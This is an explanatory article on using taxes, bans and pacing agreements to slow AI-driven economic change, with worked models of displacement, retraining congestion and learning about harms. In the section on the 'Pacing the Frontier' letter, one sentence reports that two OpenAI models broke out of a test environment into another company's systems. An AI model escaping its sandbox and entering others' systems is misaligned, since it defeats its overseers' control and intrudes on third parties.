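# Deliberately limiting the speed of AI-driven economic change as a safety measure

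## What it means to limit the pace of economic change

Artificial intelligence may end up doing a large share of the work that people now do, and governments can try to influence both how large that share becomes and how quickly it grows. A pace limit is any deliberate policy that makes AI change the economy more slowly than it otherwise would, whether through a tax, a permit, a staffing rule, a cap or an agreement among companies. Supporters hope that a slower transition would give workers time to find other jobs, let governments discover harms while they are still small, and keep people able to understand and correct what AI systems do. Opponents argue that delay withholds real benefits, that firms and countries will get round the limits, or that slowing down does nothing for safety.

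Governments have tried to slow economic change in docks, coal mines and the textile trade, but the idea of doing so for AI is recent. Shaping AI's effects on work was barely on the policy agenda in the United States before 2026, according to the Brookings report *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026).

### Three speeds

Talk of "slowing AI" usually runs together three processes that move at different rates.

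Capability is what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. It grows when developers train better models. Adoption is the share of the work AI could do that it is actually used for. It grows when firms buy the software, rewrite their procedures and get legal approval. The consequences, which are changes in jobs, prices and output, move at a third speed because they lag behind adoption. For example, if a new model can reconcile invoices, capability changes on the day of its release. A particular company may start using it two years later, keep its clerks for another year, and then shrink the department by not replacing those who leave.

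The gaps between the three can be wide. Brookings attributes the limited disruption so far mostly to organisational friction (firms' slowness in changing how they work), and little of it to labour law, workers' bargaining power or the price of the tools. In August 2026, researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still found no widespread displacement (workers losing their jobs or tasks because AI does the work), although they put the "AI employment gap" for young workers at 19%.

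Measured adoption can also mislead because it is a share of the work AI could do. If a new model doubles the range of that work and nobody changes what they use AI for, measured adoption halves.

Slowing one part of AI-driven economic change does not necessarily slow the others. If every developer stopped training new models tomorrow, firms could still keep finding new uses for existing ones, possibly for years. A rule requiring employers to keep their staff would slow job displacement without restricting AI developers.

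### The adoption curve

Economists commonly draw adoption as an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve. Growth is slow at first, when there are few users to learn from, fastest in the middle, and slow again when only the reluctant and the difficult cases remain. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, applies it to AI in this form:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa\, a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of the eventual automation that has already happened, running from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ is the speed parameter, measured per year. The equation has a convenient property: the ratio of adopted to not-yet-adopted work, $a/(1-a)$, grows exponentially at rate $\kappa$. At 10% adoption that ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9, which is 81 times as large. The time between the two points is therefore

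$$T = \frac{\ln 81}{\kappa} \approx \frac{4.39}{\kappa}$$

Halving the speed parameter doubles the length of the transition. Levy Yeyati compares a slow path with a fast one, assuming that AI already does 3.5% of all labour tasks and will eventually do 35%. The figures below are based on those assumptions and count displacement in worker-equivalents.

| | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Speed parameter $\kappa$ | 0.30 | 1.0 |
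| Years from 10% to 90% adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| Years until displacement peaks | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Displacement at the peak, % of workforce per year | 2.6 | 8.8 |
| Total displacement still to come, % of workforce | 31.5 | 31.5 |

The last row matters most. Both paths eliminate the same number of jobs, but the fast path eliminates more than three times as many in its worst year. A pure pace limit only lowers $\kappa$.

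Other policies described as slowing AI act on different parts of the curve. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), which projects AI's effects on occupations by region, uses the more general formula $L/(1+e^{-k(\tau-\tau_0)})$, where $L$ is the ceiling, $k$ the growth rate and $\tau_0$ the date of the midpoint. A three-year moratorium followed by free adoption delays the midpoint without changing the growth rate, so the pace of change peaks later but just as high. The peak could even be higher if developers spent the three years building up an overhang, a stock of unused capability that firms could then release all at once. A permanent ban lowers the ceiling. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed something close to this in August 2026 with his "Human Reserved" jobs, which Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026) describes as work that society leaves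 to people even where machines could do it. If such a reservation lapses after some years, it affects only the timing. None of the three parameters captures direction, meaning which tasks AI takes on and whether it replaces workers or helps them.

The final amount of automation is fixed in the model by assumption. In practice, a permanent tax will keep some automation unprofitable, so it will reduce the final amount as well as slow the pace. The final amount also rises as AI becomes more capable, so any fixed figure, such as 35%, is a simplification. Even when the amount of automation is the same, its speed can change what happens to people. In Levy Yeyati's calculations, more of the displaced workers leave the labour force permanently when the same job losses happen faster.

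### Why the market's pace might be wrong

Firms already choose how fast to adopt AI, and the economic case for overruling them rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than the decision-maker. A driver who joins a crowded road considers her own delay but ignores the few seconds she adds for each driver behind her. A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax after the English economist Arthur Pigou, charges the decision-maker an amount equal to the harm done to others. An example would be a petrol tax set to equal the damage that exhaust fumes do to other people's lungs.

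In Levy Yeyati's model, the retraining system becomes congested. Instructors, training places and counsellors are in limited supply, so each additional redundancy lengthens the wait for everyone already in the queue, and the firm that made the redundancy does not pay for that delay. On the slow path, this cost to others is nearly two thirds lower five years after displacement peaks than at the peak, partly because the calculation discounts later losses.

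That pattern matters for tax design, because a tax that is high during the rush and falls afterwards gives a firm much more reason to wait than a flat permanent tax, which it can't avoid by waiting. Early adoption can also have positive externalities, since later adopters learn from early adopters' mistakes. If such benefits are large, firms left alone will adopt too slowly. Levy Yeyati rules this out by assuming that, before counting losses to workers, earlier adoption is worth the same to society as to the firm. Without that assumption, the argument doesn't show that adoption is too fast.

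### Who has asked for what

The best-known early request to slow automation came from Bill Gates. In *Bill Gates*, an interview for the business site Quartz, Delaney (2017) asked him about a tax on installing robots in factories. Gates's first argument was about revenue. A worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income and social security taxes, so governments should tax a robot that takes over the job "at a similar level". He also said governments should be willing to raise the tax and "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat", to find out which communities suffer most and which transition programmes work. He worried that machines would become good enough at warehouse work, driving and room cleaning at about the same time. He preferred a tax to a ban, and named no target rate of adoption.

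Bill Gates's proposed robot tax is a mild pace limit but not quite a corrective tax, because he pegged the rate to the replaced worker's old tax bill, which could match the harm to other people only by luck. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the idea "protectionism against progress" when Gates first proposed it. Gates renewed the proposal in August 2026 and extended it to AI tokens, the units of text or data that models process. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the new tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little" and spare uses such as cheaper medicine. Gates replied to critics who fear for growth that a country made richer by innovation can afford some inefficiency to keep people employed.

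In June 2026, Brookings sorted the available policies into four groups. "Brakes" hold back the automation of labour to gain time. "Steers" push workers towards less vulnerable occupations and employers towards uses of AI that improve jobs. "Buffers" soften losses of income, and "shifts" make deeper changes to paid work and the ownership of wealth. Brookings defines brakes narrowly, as limiting labour automation "even as AI adoption expands", so a hospital could use AI on every ward provided that it did not replace the nurses with it.

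This approach is attractive because most of the benefits would continue. But somebody would have to distinguish replacement from assistance at each firm, and Brookings concedes that every current tracker of AI job losses relies on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations. The categories also overlap somewhat. Brookings classifies some state bans on using AI in place of teachers or therapists as "brakes" and New York bills that would tax companies for replacing workers as "steers", though such a tax would also slow automation.

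Two open letters followed in July 2026, within about two weeks of each other, and readers can easily infer more from both than their signatories agreed to.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the earlier statement. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it on 13 July with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. The four-sentence statement mentions speed when describing the problem, saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, "but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Its request, which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) printed in full, is for economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work to understand the economics of very powerful AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed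 to steer AI" so that it complements humans and benefits society.

The signatories do not ask for slower change. Korinek contrasted AI with steam, electricity and computers, which gave societies decades to adapt, and concluded that institutions must prepare sooner. When change outpaces adjustment, societies can slow the change or adjust faster, and the economists asked for something closer to the second. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, another signatory, wants AI development redirected away from replacing people, which concerns its direction rather than its speed. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected even to these proposals, saying that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine.

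"Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July and addressed a different subject, the pace of automated AI development. The version that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* had 1,224 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies. They wrote that their companies may be close to automating AI research, that capability could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, and that society "may need the option to buy time". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

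That request concerns the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, not jobs, prices or output. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their letter came shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Some signatories do want a slowdown, while others doubt the whole idea. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In September 2026 the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further than the employees and called on the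 companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). This framework would also govern the development of AI, not its use in the economy.

Neither July letter is evidence that economists or AI developers as a group want slower economic change. The employees' proposal could still slow it, because if capability grew more slowly, so would the amount of work that AI could automate. When Anthropic endorsed the employees' letter, it spoke of pacing the frontier "so society can prepare". But any effect on the economy would be indirect and late, because so much existing capability is still unused. For the next several years, a government worried about displacement would achieve more by limiting adoption than by limiting capability.

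### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone who wants to limit the pace of economic change has to answer several questions, roughly in this order, and a vague answer to an early question undermines the answers to later ones.

1. **What the time is for.** Retraining workers, finding out about harms and preserving human oversight (the ability of people and institutions to understand, check, correct and stop what AI systems do) may call for quite different speeds. Time alone delivers none of them. Somebody has to use it.
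2. **What rate is tolerable.** The purpose supplies the units: redundancies per year against the number of workers who can retrain, or growth in use per year against how long a harm takes to show itself.
3. **How fast the economy is actually changing.** If 1% of workers lose their jobs to AI each year, a ceiling of 3% does nothing.
4. **Which instrument to use.** A tax fixes the price of automating and leaves the resulting speed uncertain. A cap fixes the speed and leaves the price uncertain.
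5. **What the delay costs.** This includes cheaper goods and better medicine that arrive later, and the losses may fall on people who were never at risk of displacement.
6. **How to stop defection.** Activity can move to firms or countries that the limit does not cover, a problem known as leakage.
7. **Whether people gained any control.** The designer needs a test for this before the limit starts, together with a rule for when to loosen it, tighten it or let it end.

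## Setting a rate by how fast workers can adjust

If a pace limit exists to protect workers, the tolerable rate of displacement depends on how quickly people who lose their jobs can move into other work. Economists who have modelled this process disagree about what slows it. Levy Yeyati blames a shortage of retraining capacity. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, add that displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, stress how rarely workers leave declining occupations. Each obstacle can make a fast transition more harmful than a slow one with the same number of lost jobs. But the remedies differ, and not all involve slowing the technology itself.

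### The retraining queue

Levy Yeyati's fast path packs the same job losses into less than a third of the time. The size of the worst year follows from the adoption curve. If $\bar\imath$ is the share of tasks that AI eventually automates (35% in his main case), yearly displacement is $\bar\imath\,\kappa\,a(1-a)$. The product $a(1-a)$ is largest halfway through, where it equals one quarter, so

$$\text{peak displacement} = \frac{\bar\imath\,\kappa}{4}$$

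Raising $\kappa$ from 0.3 to 1.0 therefore raises the peak from 2.6% of the workforce per year to 8.75%.

These workers enter a retraining system that can return at most $Z$ people to employment each year. The number who actually get through is

$$M = Z\left(1 - e^{-\rho_0 U/Z}\right)$$

where $U$ is the number still in the system and $\rho_0$ is the rate at which each would finish if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets $\rho_0$ at 1.26 per year, which means an average of about nine and a half months, using records from a federal training programme in the United States. When few people are waiting, almost every extra entrant adds an extra completion. When many are waiting, completions level off at $Z$ and newcomers only lengthen the queue.

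His reference case sets $Z$ at 2.6% of the workforce per year, equal to peak displacement on the slow path. If 2% of the workforce is in the queue, the formula gives completions of 1.6% of the workforce per year and, if nobody gives up, an average wait of about 15 months. With 8% in the queue, completions rise only to 2.6% and the wait exceeds three years.

Some people leave the labour force instead of waiting. In the model, chances to leave, for example through disability insurance or early retirement, arise at random, and a worker takes one if it is worth more to her than staying in the queue. Faster adoption makes staying less attractive because it lengthens the wait and because the people who do finish enter their new occupations at around the same time, which temporarily lowers wages there.

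As a result, 8.0% of displaced workers leave for good on the slow path, compared with 26.0% on the fast one. That is about 2.5% and 8.2% of the whole workforce, even though the number of jobs automated is the same on both paths.

Only the 26% figure is a result of the model, because Levy Yeyati tuned it to produce roughly 8% on the slow path, his estimate from a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether those people stayed out of the labor force. It also shows exit rising steeply with age, from 4% at ages 20 to 34 to 18% at ages 55 to 67, whereas the model uses one average worker. To estimate how strongly people respond to a longer wait, he used studies of extended unemployment benefits and assumed that a quarter of the withdrawals in them were lasting.

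### What the extra speed has to be worth

Fast adoption also brings productivity gains forward, so the harm to workers has to be weighed against those gains. Levy Yeyati estimates that for the fast path to break even with the slow one in market output, labour productivity would have to end up 12.0% above its starting level. About 8.1 percentage points of that would offset the lost earnings of people who leave the labour force, and 3.8 would offset the time others spend getting back to work.

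The threshold for welfare is lower, at 7.2%, because time outside employment has some value. Levy Yeyati values it at 58% of lost earnings, a figure from an experiment with job applicants. He doesn't give displaced workers' losses extra weight, so a government that did would want a larger gain before accepting the fast path.

Estimates of the actual gain fall on both sides of these thresholds. He uses 1.4%, based on the working time people report saving, and a range of 4.1% to 9.4%, derived from work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the reference case, only the top of that range justifies the fast path on welfare grounds, and even that gain is too small to justify it on output. But forecasts of AI's effects go far beyond 9.4%. A gain of 20% would justify the fast path on both measures at every retraining capacity he considers.

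Retraining capacity changes the thresholds in an unexpected way:

| Retraining capacity, % of workforce per year | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

In the table, as capacity shrinks, the extra share of displaced workers who leave when adoption is fast rather than slow first grows. It then falls slightly, because so many already leave when adoption is slow. At half the reference capacity, 24.4% leave under slow adoption and 45.3% under fast adoption. A country with hardly any retraining may therefore gain less from a modest pace limit than one with a middling system. Such a country would need much slower adoption or more capacity.

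In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, Levy Yeyati made the stronger argument that there is a single best adoption speed, that the market moves faster than that, and that governments should expand retraining and then let adoption accelerate. The November version drops the claim of a single best speed and compares particular speeds instead.

Levy Yeyati's formulas can still be used to calculate a rough ceiling on the speed of adoption. Keeping peak displacement within retraining capacity requires $\kappa \le 4Z/\bar\imath$, so the move from 10% to 90% adoption must take at least about $1.1\,\bar\imath/Z$ years. At the reference capacity, this minimum is 14.6 years, the same as on the slow path. Half the capacity would require 29 years, and double would require a little over 7. Levy Yeyati does not propose this rule, and it is lenient, since each worker's chance of finishing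 retraining already falls well below the uncrowded rate on the slow path.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured $Z$. The reference value would mean that roughly four and a half million Americans successfully change work each year through all channels. The federal programme trained 37,119 dislocated workers in its 2024 programme year, but that figure is a poor guide to the total because people find new work in many other ways. Until someone measures how completion rates respond to crowding, a ceiling calculated this way could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

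### Workers who cannot borrow

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers' wages fall when firms automate their occupation. The workers get occasional chances to move to another occupation, with no queue for retraining. Those who move are unemployed for a few months and permanently lose 18% of their productivity because some of their skills don't transfer. Their income therefore drops and later partly recovers. Anyone who expected this would want to borrow to get through the bad years, but these workers have few savings and no access to credit.

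Suppose a displaced clerk expects to be able to spend 20% more in ten years than she can today. Under the preferences Beraja and Zorzi assume, a dollar in ten years is worth about 56 cents to her now, while it is worth 82 cents to an investor who earns 2% interest. She would repay up to $1.79 in ten years for a dollar today, and the investor would accept $1.22. Both would gain from the loan, but no bank will make it, so the outcome is inefficient.

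Firms plan their automation using the investor's valuation of present and future income. The output gains build up over the years as workers move to occupations where they are more productive, but the wage losses come early, when the clerk most needs the money. Some automation therefore goes ahead that would not be worthwhile if firms also took her valuation into account. Slowing automation gives her more income early and less later, so it is a crude substitute for the loan she cannot get.

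This is a pecuniary externality, which works through prices or wages rather than something physical such as smoke. Such effects usually just move money from one person to another, which is no efficiency reason to intervene, but here there is one because the two sides value the timing of income differently. Beraja and Zorzi separate this argument from the ordinary case for helping the losers by weighting people's welfare so that the government has no motive to redistribute, and they find that taxing automation is still worthwhile.

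They then fit a fuller version of the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The best automation tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% or 7% after a decade, and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. The tax disappears in the long run because new workers can choose other occupations from the start.

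The overall welfare gain is modest, equivalent to 0.20% of consumption. Welfare rises by 0.80% for workers in automated occupations but falls by 0.19% for other workers and 0.08% for new generations. In the simpler theoretical model, a government that also restrains movement between occupations can help displaced workers without hurting anybody, but the tax alone leaves some people worse off.

Earlier versions of this work reported much larger effects, and people may still come across the old numbers. In their October 2022 draft, Beraja and Zorzi reported that the government should slow automation by a factor of at least two, for a gain of about 4% of consumption, or 6% if it also valued redistribution. Dartmouth's announcement, *Study*, publicised the halved pace and the 4% gain, and mentioned taxing automation for about 40 years. The final article appeared online in 2024 and in print in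 2025. Its slowdown is a little over a quarter, and its overall gain is one twentieth of the old figure. In the journal abstract, Beraja and Zorzi claim only "meaningful welfare gains". The final article still supports slowing automation, but the size of the result depends heavily on how the model is set up.

Governments could help workers with cash instead of delaying automation. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements with a present value of $19,116 per worker in automated occupations would help those workers as much as the tax does, at a total cost of about $1.1 trillion. By comparison, Congress budgeted $551 million in 2022 for Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. If a government can fund the supplements and identify who should receive them, this argument for slowing automation largely disappears.

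### Taxing a technology or having it progress more slowly

Lehr and Restrepo arrive at similar taxes from a different starting point, an economy with no inefficiencies. The winners and losers were identical before the technology arrived, and the tax is a way to even out their luck.

They picture each job as an island. On some islands, a machine becomes able to do exactly what the workers do, and it gets cheaper over time. Nobody will pay a worker there more than the machine costs, so the machine's cost sets the wage. That makes a tax on machines a powerful way to help: a 10% tax raises the wages of people still on the island 10% above the machine's untaxed cost. The best tax rate at any moment is

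$$\tau_t = \sum_x \frac{\ell_{x,t}\,w_{x,t}}{m_t}\left(\frac{\chi_{x,t}}{\bar\chi_t}-1\right)\left(-\frac{\partial \ln w_{x,t}}{\partial \ln k_t}\right)$$

For each island $x$, $\ell$ is the number of workers and $w$ is their wage. Total spending on the machines is $m$, and $k$ is the quantity in use. The first bracket compares the social value of an extra dollar on that island, $\chi$, with the average across all workers, $\bar\chi$. It is large when the people there have had to cut their consumption sharply. The last bracket measures how much the wage falls when machines are added. As workers leave the disrupted islands, $\ell$ shrinks there and the tax gradually falls to zero.

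Lehr and Restrepo apply this to the automation of routine jobs after 1985 and to competition from Chinese imports after 1991. They summarise the results as taxes of 5% to 10%, phased out over time. For automation, the initial rate ranges from 7% to 16%, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks. Without a tax, workers in the disrupted jobs lose the equivalent of 1% to 3% of consumption, while everyone else gains about 8%. The tax improves the outcome for the disrupted workers by 2 to 4 percentage points and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. If workers can save, the best policy holds the technology back almost completely for four or five years, so that they can build up savings and start moving to other jobs.

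Lehr and Restrepo deny that this is an argument for slower technological progress. A tax makes a technology more expensive to use, whereas slower progress leaves it more expensive to produce. Workers' wages rise by the same amount either way, but the cost to society is very different.

Suppose machines perform 1,000 units of a task at a cost of $100 each, and a 5% tax raises the price to $105. If 40 of the units were worth less than $105 to buyers, the buyers now do without them, and society loses the difference between what those units were worth and what they cost. That loss averages about $2.50 per unit, or $100 in total. Buyers pay $4,800 in tax on the other 960 units, but the government can return that money to people.

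Now suppose there is no tax, but slower progress has left the machine costing $105 to build and run. Buyers face the same price and give up the same 40 units, so they still lose $100. The $4,800 is now a loss as well, because it pays for labour and materials that a better machine would have saved. The total cost is $4,900 instead of $100.

With the tax halved to 2.5%, about 20 units disappear at an average loss of $1.25, or $25 in total. The waste falls by three quarters, while the benefit to wages falls only by half. A small enough tax therefore does very little damage relative to the help it gives, so some tax is always worthwhile in the model while workers are stuck. Economists call the waste from a small tax a second-order loss and the extra cost of a worse machine a first-order loss.

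Lehr and Restrepo simulate technological progress that is 50% slower but ends at the same level. Even with no tax on automation, the slowdown reduces welfare by 0.42% for routine jobs and by 0.05% for Chinese imports. Under the best taxes, faster progress always helps, because the government can use the tax to reproduce the effects of a slower path and keep the revenue. Without those taxes, slower progress could in theory raise welfare if displaced workers suffered badly enough, moved to other work slowly enough and the technology reached them early enough, but neither of the two American cases came close to meeting these conditions.

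If the aim is to protect workers, this is another reason to limit AI adoption instead of capability. It also means that two limits with the same effect on speed can have very different economic costs. An auctioned permit raises revenue much as a tax does, while months of paperwork use up people's time. The comparison treats technical progress as free, so it ignores any research spending that a slowdown would save. It also covers only wages and output, so it doesn't show whether capability should be slowed because the systems are dangerous.

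### How well the models fit AI

The three models use very different figures for how fast people adjust. In Levy Yeyati's, a displaced worker with no queue ahead of her returns to work within ten months on average. In Lehr and Restrepo's, a worker in a disrupted routine job has a 2.7% chance of leaving it each year, which implies an average of 37 years before leaving, so many would retire first. Beraja and Zorzi assume that 10% of all workers change occupation in an ordinary year.

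These numbers describe different groups. Levy Yeyati's come from people who had lost their jobs and enrolled in training, many of whom were probably better placed than the average displaced worker. Lehr and Restrepo inferred theirs from the slow wage growth of everyone who had held a routine job, including those who kept it at lower pay. Both can be right, but a government would set a very different limit depending on which it used as the speed at which workers adjust.

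Past automation may also be a poor guide to AI. The shocks behind both tax estimates unfolded over decades, while Levy Yeyati's fast path is mostly over in less than five years. Beraja and Zorzi found larger gains from slowing down when the wage gap between occupations opened faster than it has in the past, which suggests that their 0.20% estimate is too low for rapid AI adoption. But they also note that AI for processing language tends to affect better-paid, skilled workers who can borrow more easily, which weakens their mechanism. Nobody has yet determined which effect is larger.

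A more serious problem is that in all three models, displaced workers can move to work that automation does not disrupt. Levy Yeyati's absorbing sector has its own technology, which automation elsewhere does not affect. Beraja and Zorzi's model includes an occupation that firms cannot automate, and its wages rise as the rest of the economy automates. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers can move to undisrupted "islands". AI may not leave workers such an option, because a system that can do accounts may soon be able to do the job that the accountant retrained for.

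*GATE* (2025), a model of economy-wide AI automation, models workers moving into tasks that AI has not yet taken over, which become fewer as automation advances. Users can choose between two extremes, in which workers either move instantly and without friction or never move. The second is a useful worst case, but *GATE* leaves the realistic middle case, in which people retrain slowly for jobs that may also disappear, for a later version.

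If AI automates the destination jobs as well, the three arguments for delay come apart:

- In Levy Yeyati's model, retraining would be worth less, so more people would leave the labour force on the slow path too. As with very scarce capacity, slowing down might then prevent less of the harm.
- Beraja and Zorzi's efficiency argument would fail altogether. It depends on workers expecting their income to recover. Someone who expects a permanent loss has no reason to borrow, so a lack of credit does her no extra harm. The ordinary case for helping the losers would remain.
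- Lehr and Restrepo's tax fades because workers leave the disrupted islands. If they have nowhere to go, the reason for the tax persists, and a temporary measure becomes a permanent one.

New kinds of human work could prevent this, as they did after earlier waves of automation. Levy Yeyati's February version includes an extension in which new tasks appear at their own rate. The aim of a pace limit would then be to give those tasks time to appear, rather than to clear a backlog of workers waiting to retrain.

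Finally, the results are sensitive to the fixed end point that each model assumes. If AI eventually automates 25% of tasks instead of 35%, Levy Yeyati's break-even gain for welfare falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. At 45% it rises to 9.9%. Few of his other assumptions matter as much, and nobody knows the right figure. A limit set as a length of time, such as fifteen years, would be wrong if the end point changed. A ceiling on displaced workers per year would be less affected, because it depends on retraining capacity rather than a forecast. But if automation never levelled off, even displacement at the reference capacity of 2.6% a year would add up to about a quarter of the workforce every decade.

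## Setting a rate by how fast harms come to light

A pace limit can also give society time to discover AI's harms before most of the economy depends on AI. Whether waiting helps depends on whether the evidence builds up with time or with use. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to one user in 100,000. The fault will probably surface after a few hundred thousand people have used it, whether that takes a week or ten years. Slower adoption delays the discovery but spares hardly anyone, because about as many people are hurt before anyone notices.

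Suppose that pupils who write with AI gradually lose the ability to write without it. The decline would take years to show, whether a thousand pupils used AI or ten million, and everyone who started in the meantime would be exposed.

Discovering the chatbot's fault requires more use (learning by doing), while discovering the pupils' decline requires only time (learning by waiting). Economists reach nearly opposite conclusions about the right pace depending on which kind of learning they assume.

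### When evidence arrives with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. Their examples for AI are mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks and disinformation that harms democracy.

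Let $\mu$ be the probability that a disaster will ever happen, and $\lambda$ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming at all. As long as nothing goes wrong, the probability falls:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\,\mu(1-\mu)$$

This is the logistic adoption curve with a minus sign, so the odds of a disaster shrink exponentially at rate $\lambda$. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%. The probability falls even if nobody uses the technology, because they assume that the arrival date does not depend on how many sectors have adopted it.

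A sector should switch when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

Here $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ are the quality of the old and new technologies, which grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$. The sector's suitability for the new technology is $\alpha$, the damage that technology would do there in a disaster is $\delta$, the rate at which society discounts the future is $\rho$, and the chance that the sector could not switch back is $\eta$.

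The left side is what the sector gains now by switching. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which is the chance that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot go back, multiplied by the value of everything it would then lose. If every sector could switch back, $\eta$ and the whole right side would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive. Waiting has value in this model only because adoption may be irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

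As $\mu$ falls and the new technology pulls ahead, the least harmful sectors switch first and the more harmful ones follow. Adoption starts slowly and later speeds up. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, each sector has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. Solving the condition with their numbers gives the intermediate dates:

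| | Improves 2.6% a year | Improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors adopt | year 18 | year 9 |
| Half of sectors have adopted | year 35 | year 48 |
| All sectors have adopted | year 43 | year 59 |

Adoption of the faster-improving technology should start earlier, because it becomes clearly better sooner, but from about year 22 onwards fewer sectors should be using it than the slower-improving one. One reason is that its harms grow with its power. The damage from getting stuck with a harmful technology is about 71 times the first year's net damage with growth of 2.6%, and 500 times with growth of 3.8%. The other reason is that the benefits also grow quickly, so most of their value lies in the distant future and a few years' delay loses little of it.

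The 3.8% case exaggerates the effect because it is just below the 4% discount rate, at which the future would become infinitely valuable and the calculation would break down. The result reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. There the technology is worth having in the long run even after a disaster, and faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

The dates also depend heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If the average wait were two years instead of 20 and nothing else changed, all sectors could adopt the slower-improving technology by year 12. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20 years for illustration and acknowledge huge uncertainty about the true values.

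### Barring the most harmful uses first

In this model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, spreading disinformation can be profitable for a social media platform, so a sector that should adopt last may adopt first. A uniform tax would delay adoption in every sector without correcting the order.

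Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider barring the most harmful sectors from using the technology until a set date and leaving the others free to choose. They prove that some ban of this kind always improves on no regulation when firms ignore part of the harm in every sector. Adding a uniform tax generally improves the outcome further. The regulator needs a reasonable idea of which sectors would do the most damage, but she doesn't need to know exactly how much each would do. The tolerable rate of adoption would then differ by use, from zero in some sectors to unlimited in others.

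### When harm shows only in use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) keeps the uncertainty about harm but changes how society learns about it. The model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of AI that society has adopted. Society therefore learns nothing if it adopts no AI, and finds out for certain whether AI is harmful if it adopts fully.

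Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. Society values the second period at 0.9 of the first. If adoption can be undone, society can adopt fully, find out, and drop AI if it proves harmful. With $\mu$ again the probability of harm, the expected payoff is

$$1 - 4\mu + 0.9\,(1-\mu)$$

This is positive as long as $\mu$ is below $1.9/4.9$, or about 39%. Without learning, the limit would be 25%, where expected damage equals the benefit. At a 30% chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 in the second, because it will continue only if AI turns out to be safe.

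If adoption cannot be undone, the harm continues into the second period for everyone who has already adopted. Holding some users back then has value, because society can keep them out if bad news arrives. Full adoption is best only up to a probability of $1/6.7$, or about 15%. The best choices are:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If adoption can be undone | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15% | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
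| 15% to 29% | Adopt fully | Adopt partly, from all of it down to about 40% |
| 29% to 39% | Adopt fully | Do not adopt |
| Above 39% | Do not adopt | Do not adopt |

Two of these limits differ from the formulas in the January 2024 draft. The draft's formula for reversible adoption has a minus sign where the payoff requires a plus, which would raise the limit from 39% to 61%. A limit of 61% cannot be right, because the payoff above is already negative at a 50% chance of harm. For the point where partial adoption ends, the draft's formula gives 33%, but calculating it from the draft's payoffs gives 29%. Neither error affects the general conclusion, which Gans (2025) repeats in the abstract of the published article, that learning generally favours faster adoption when it requires real use, and more so when adoption is reversible.

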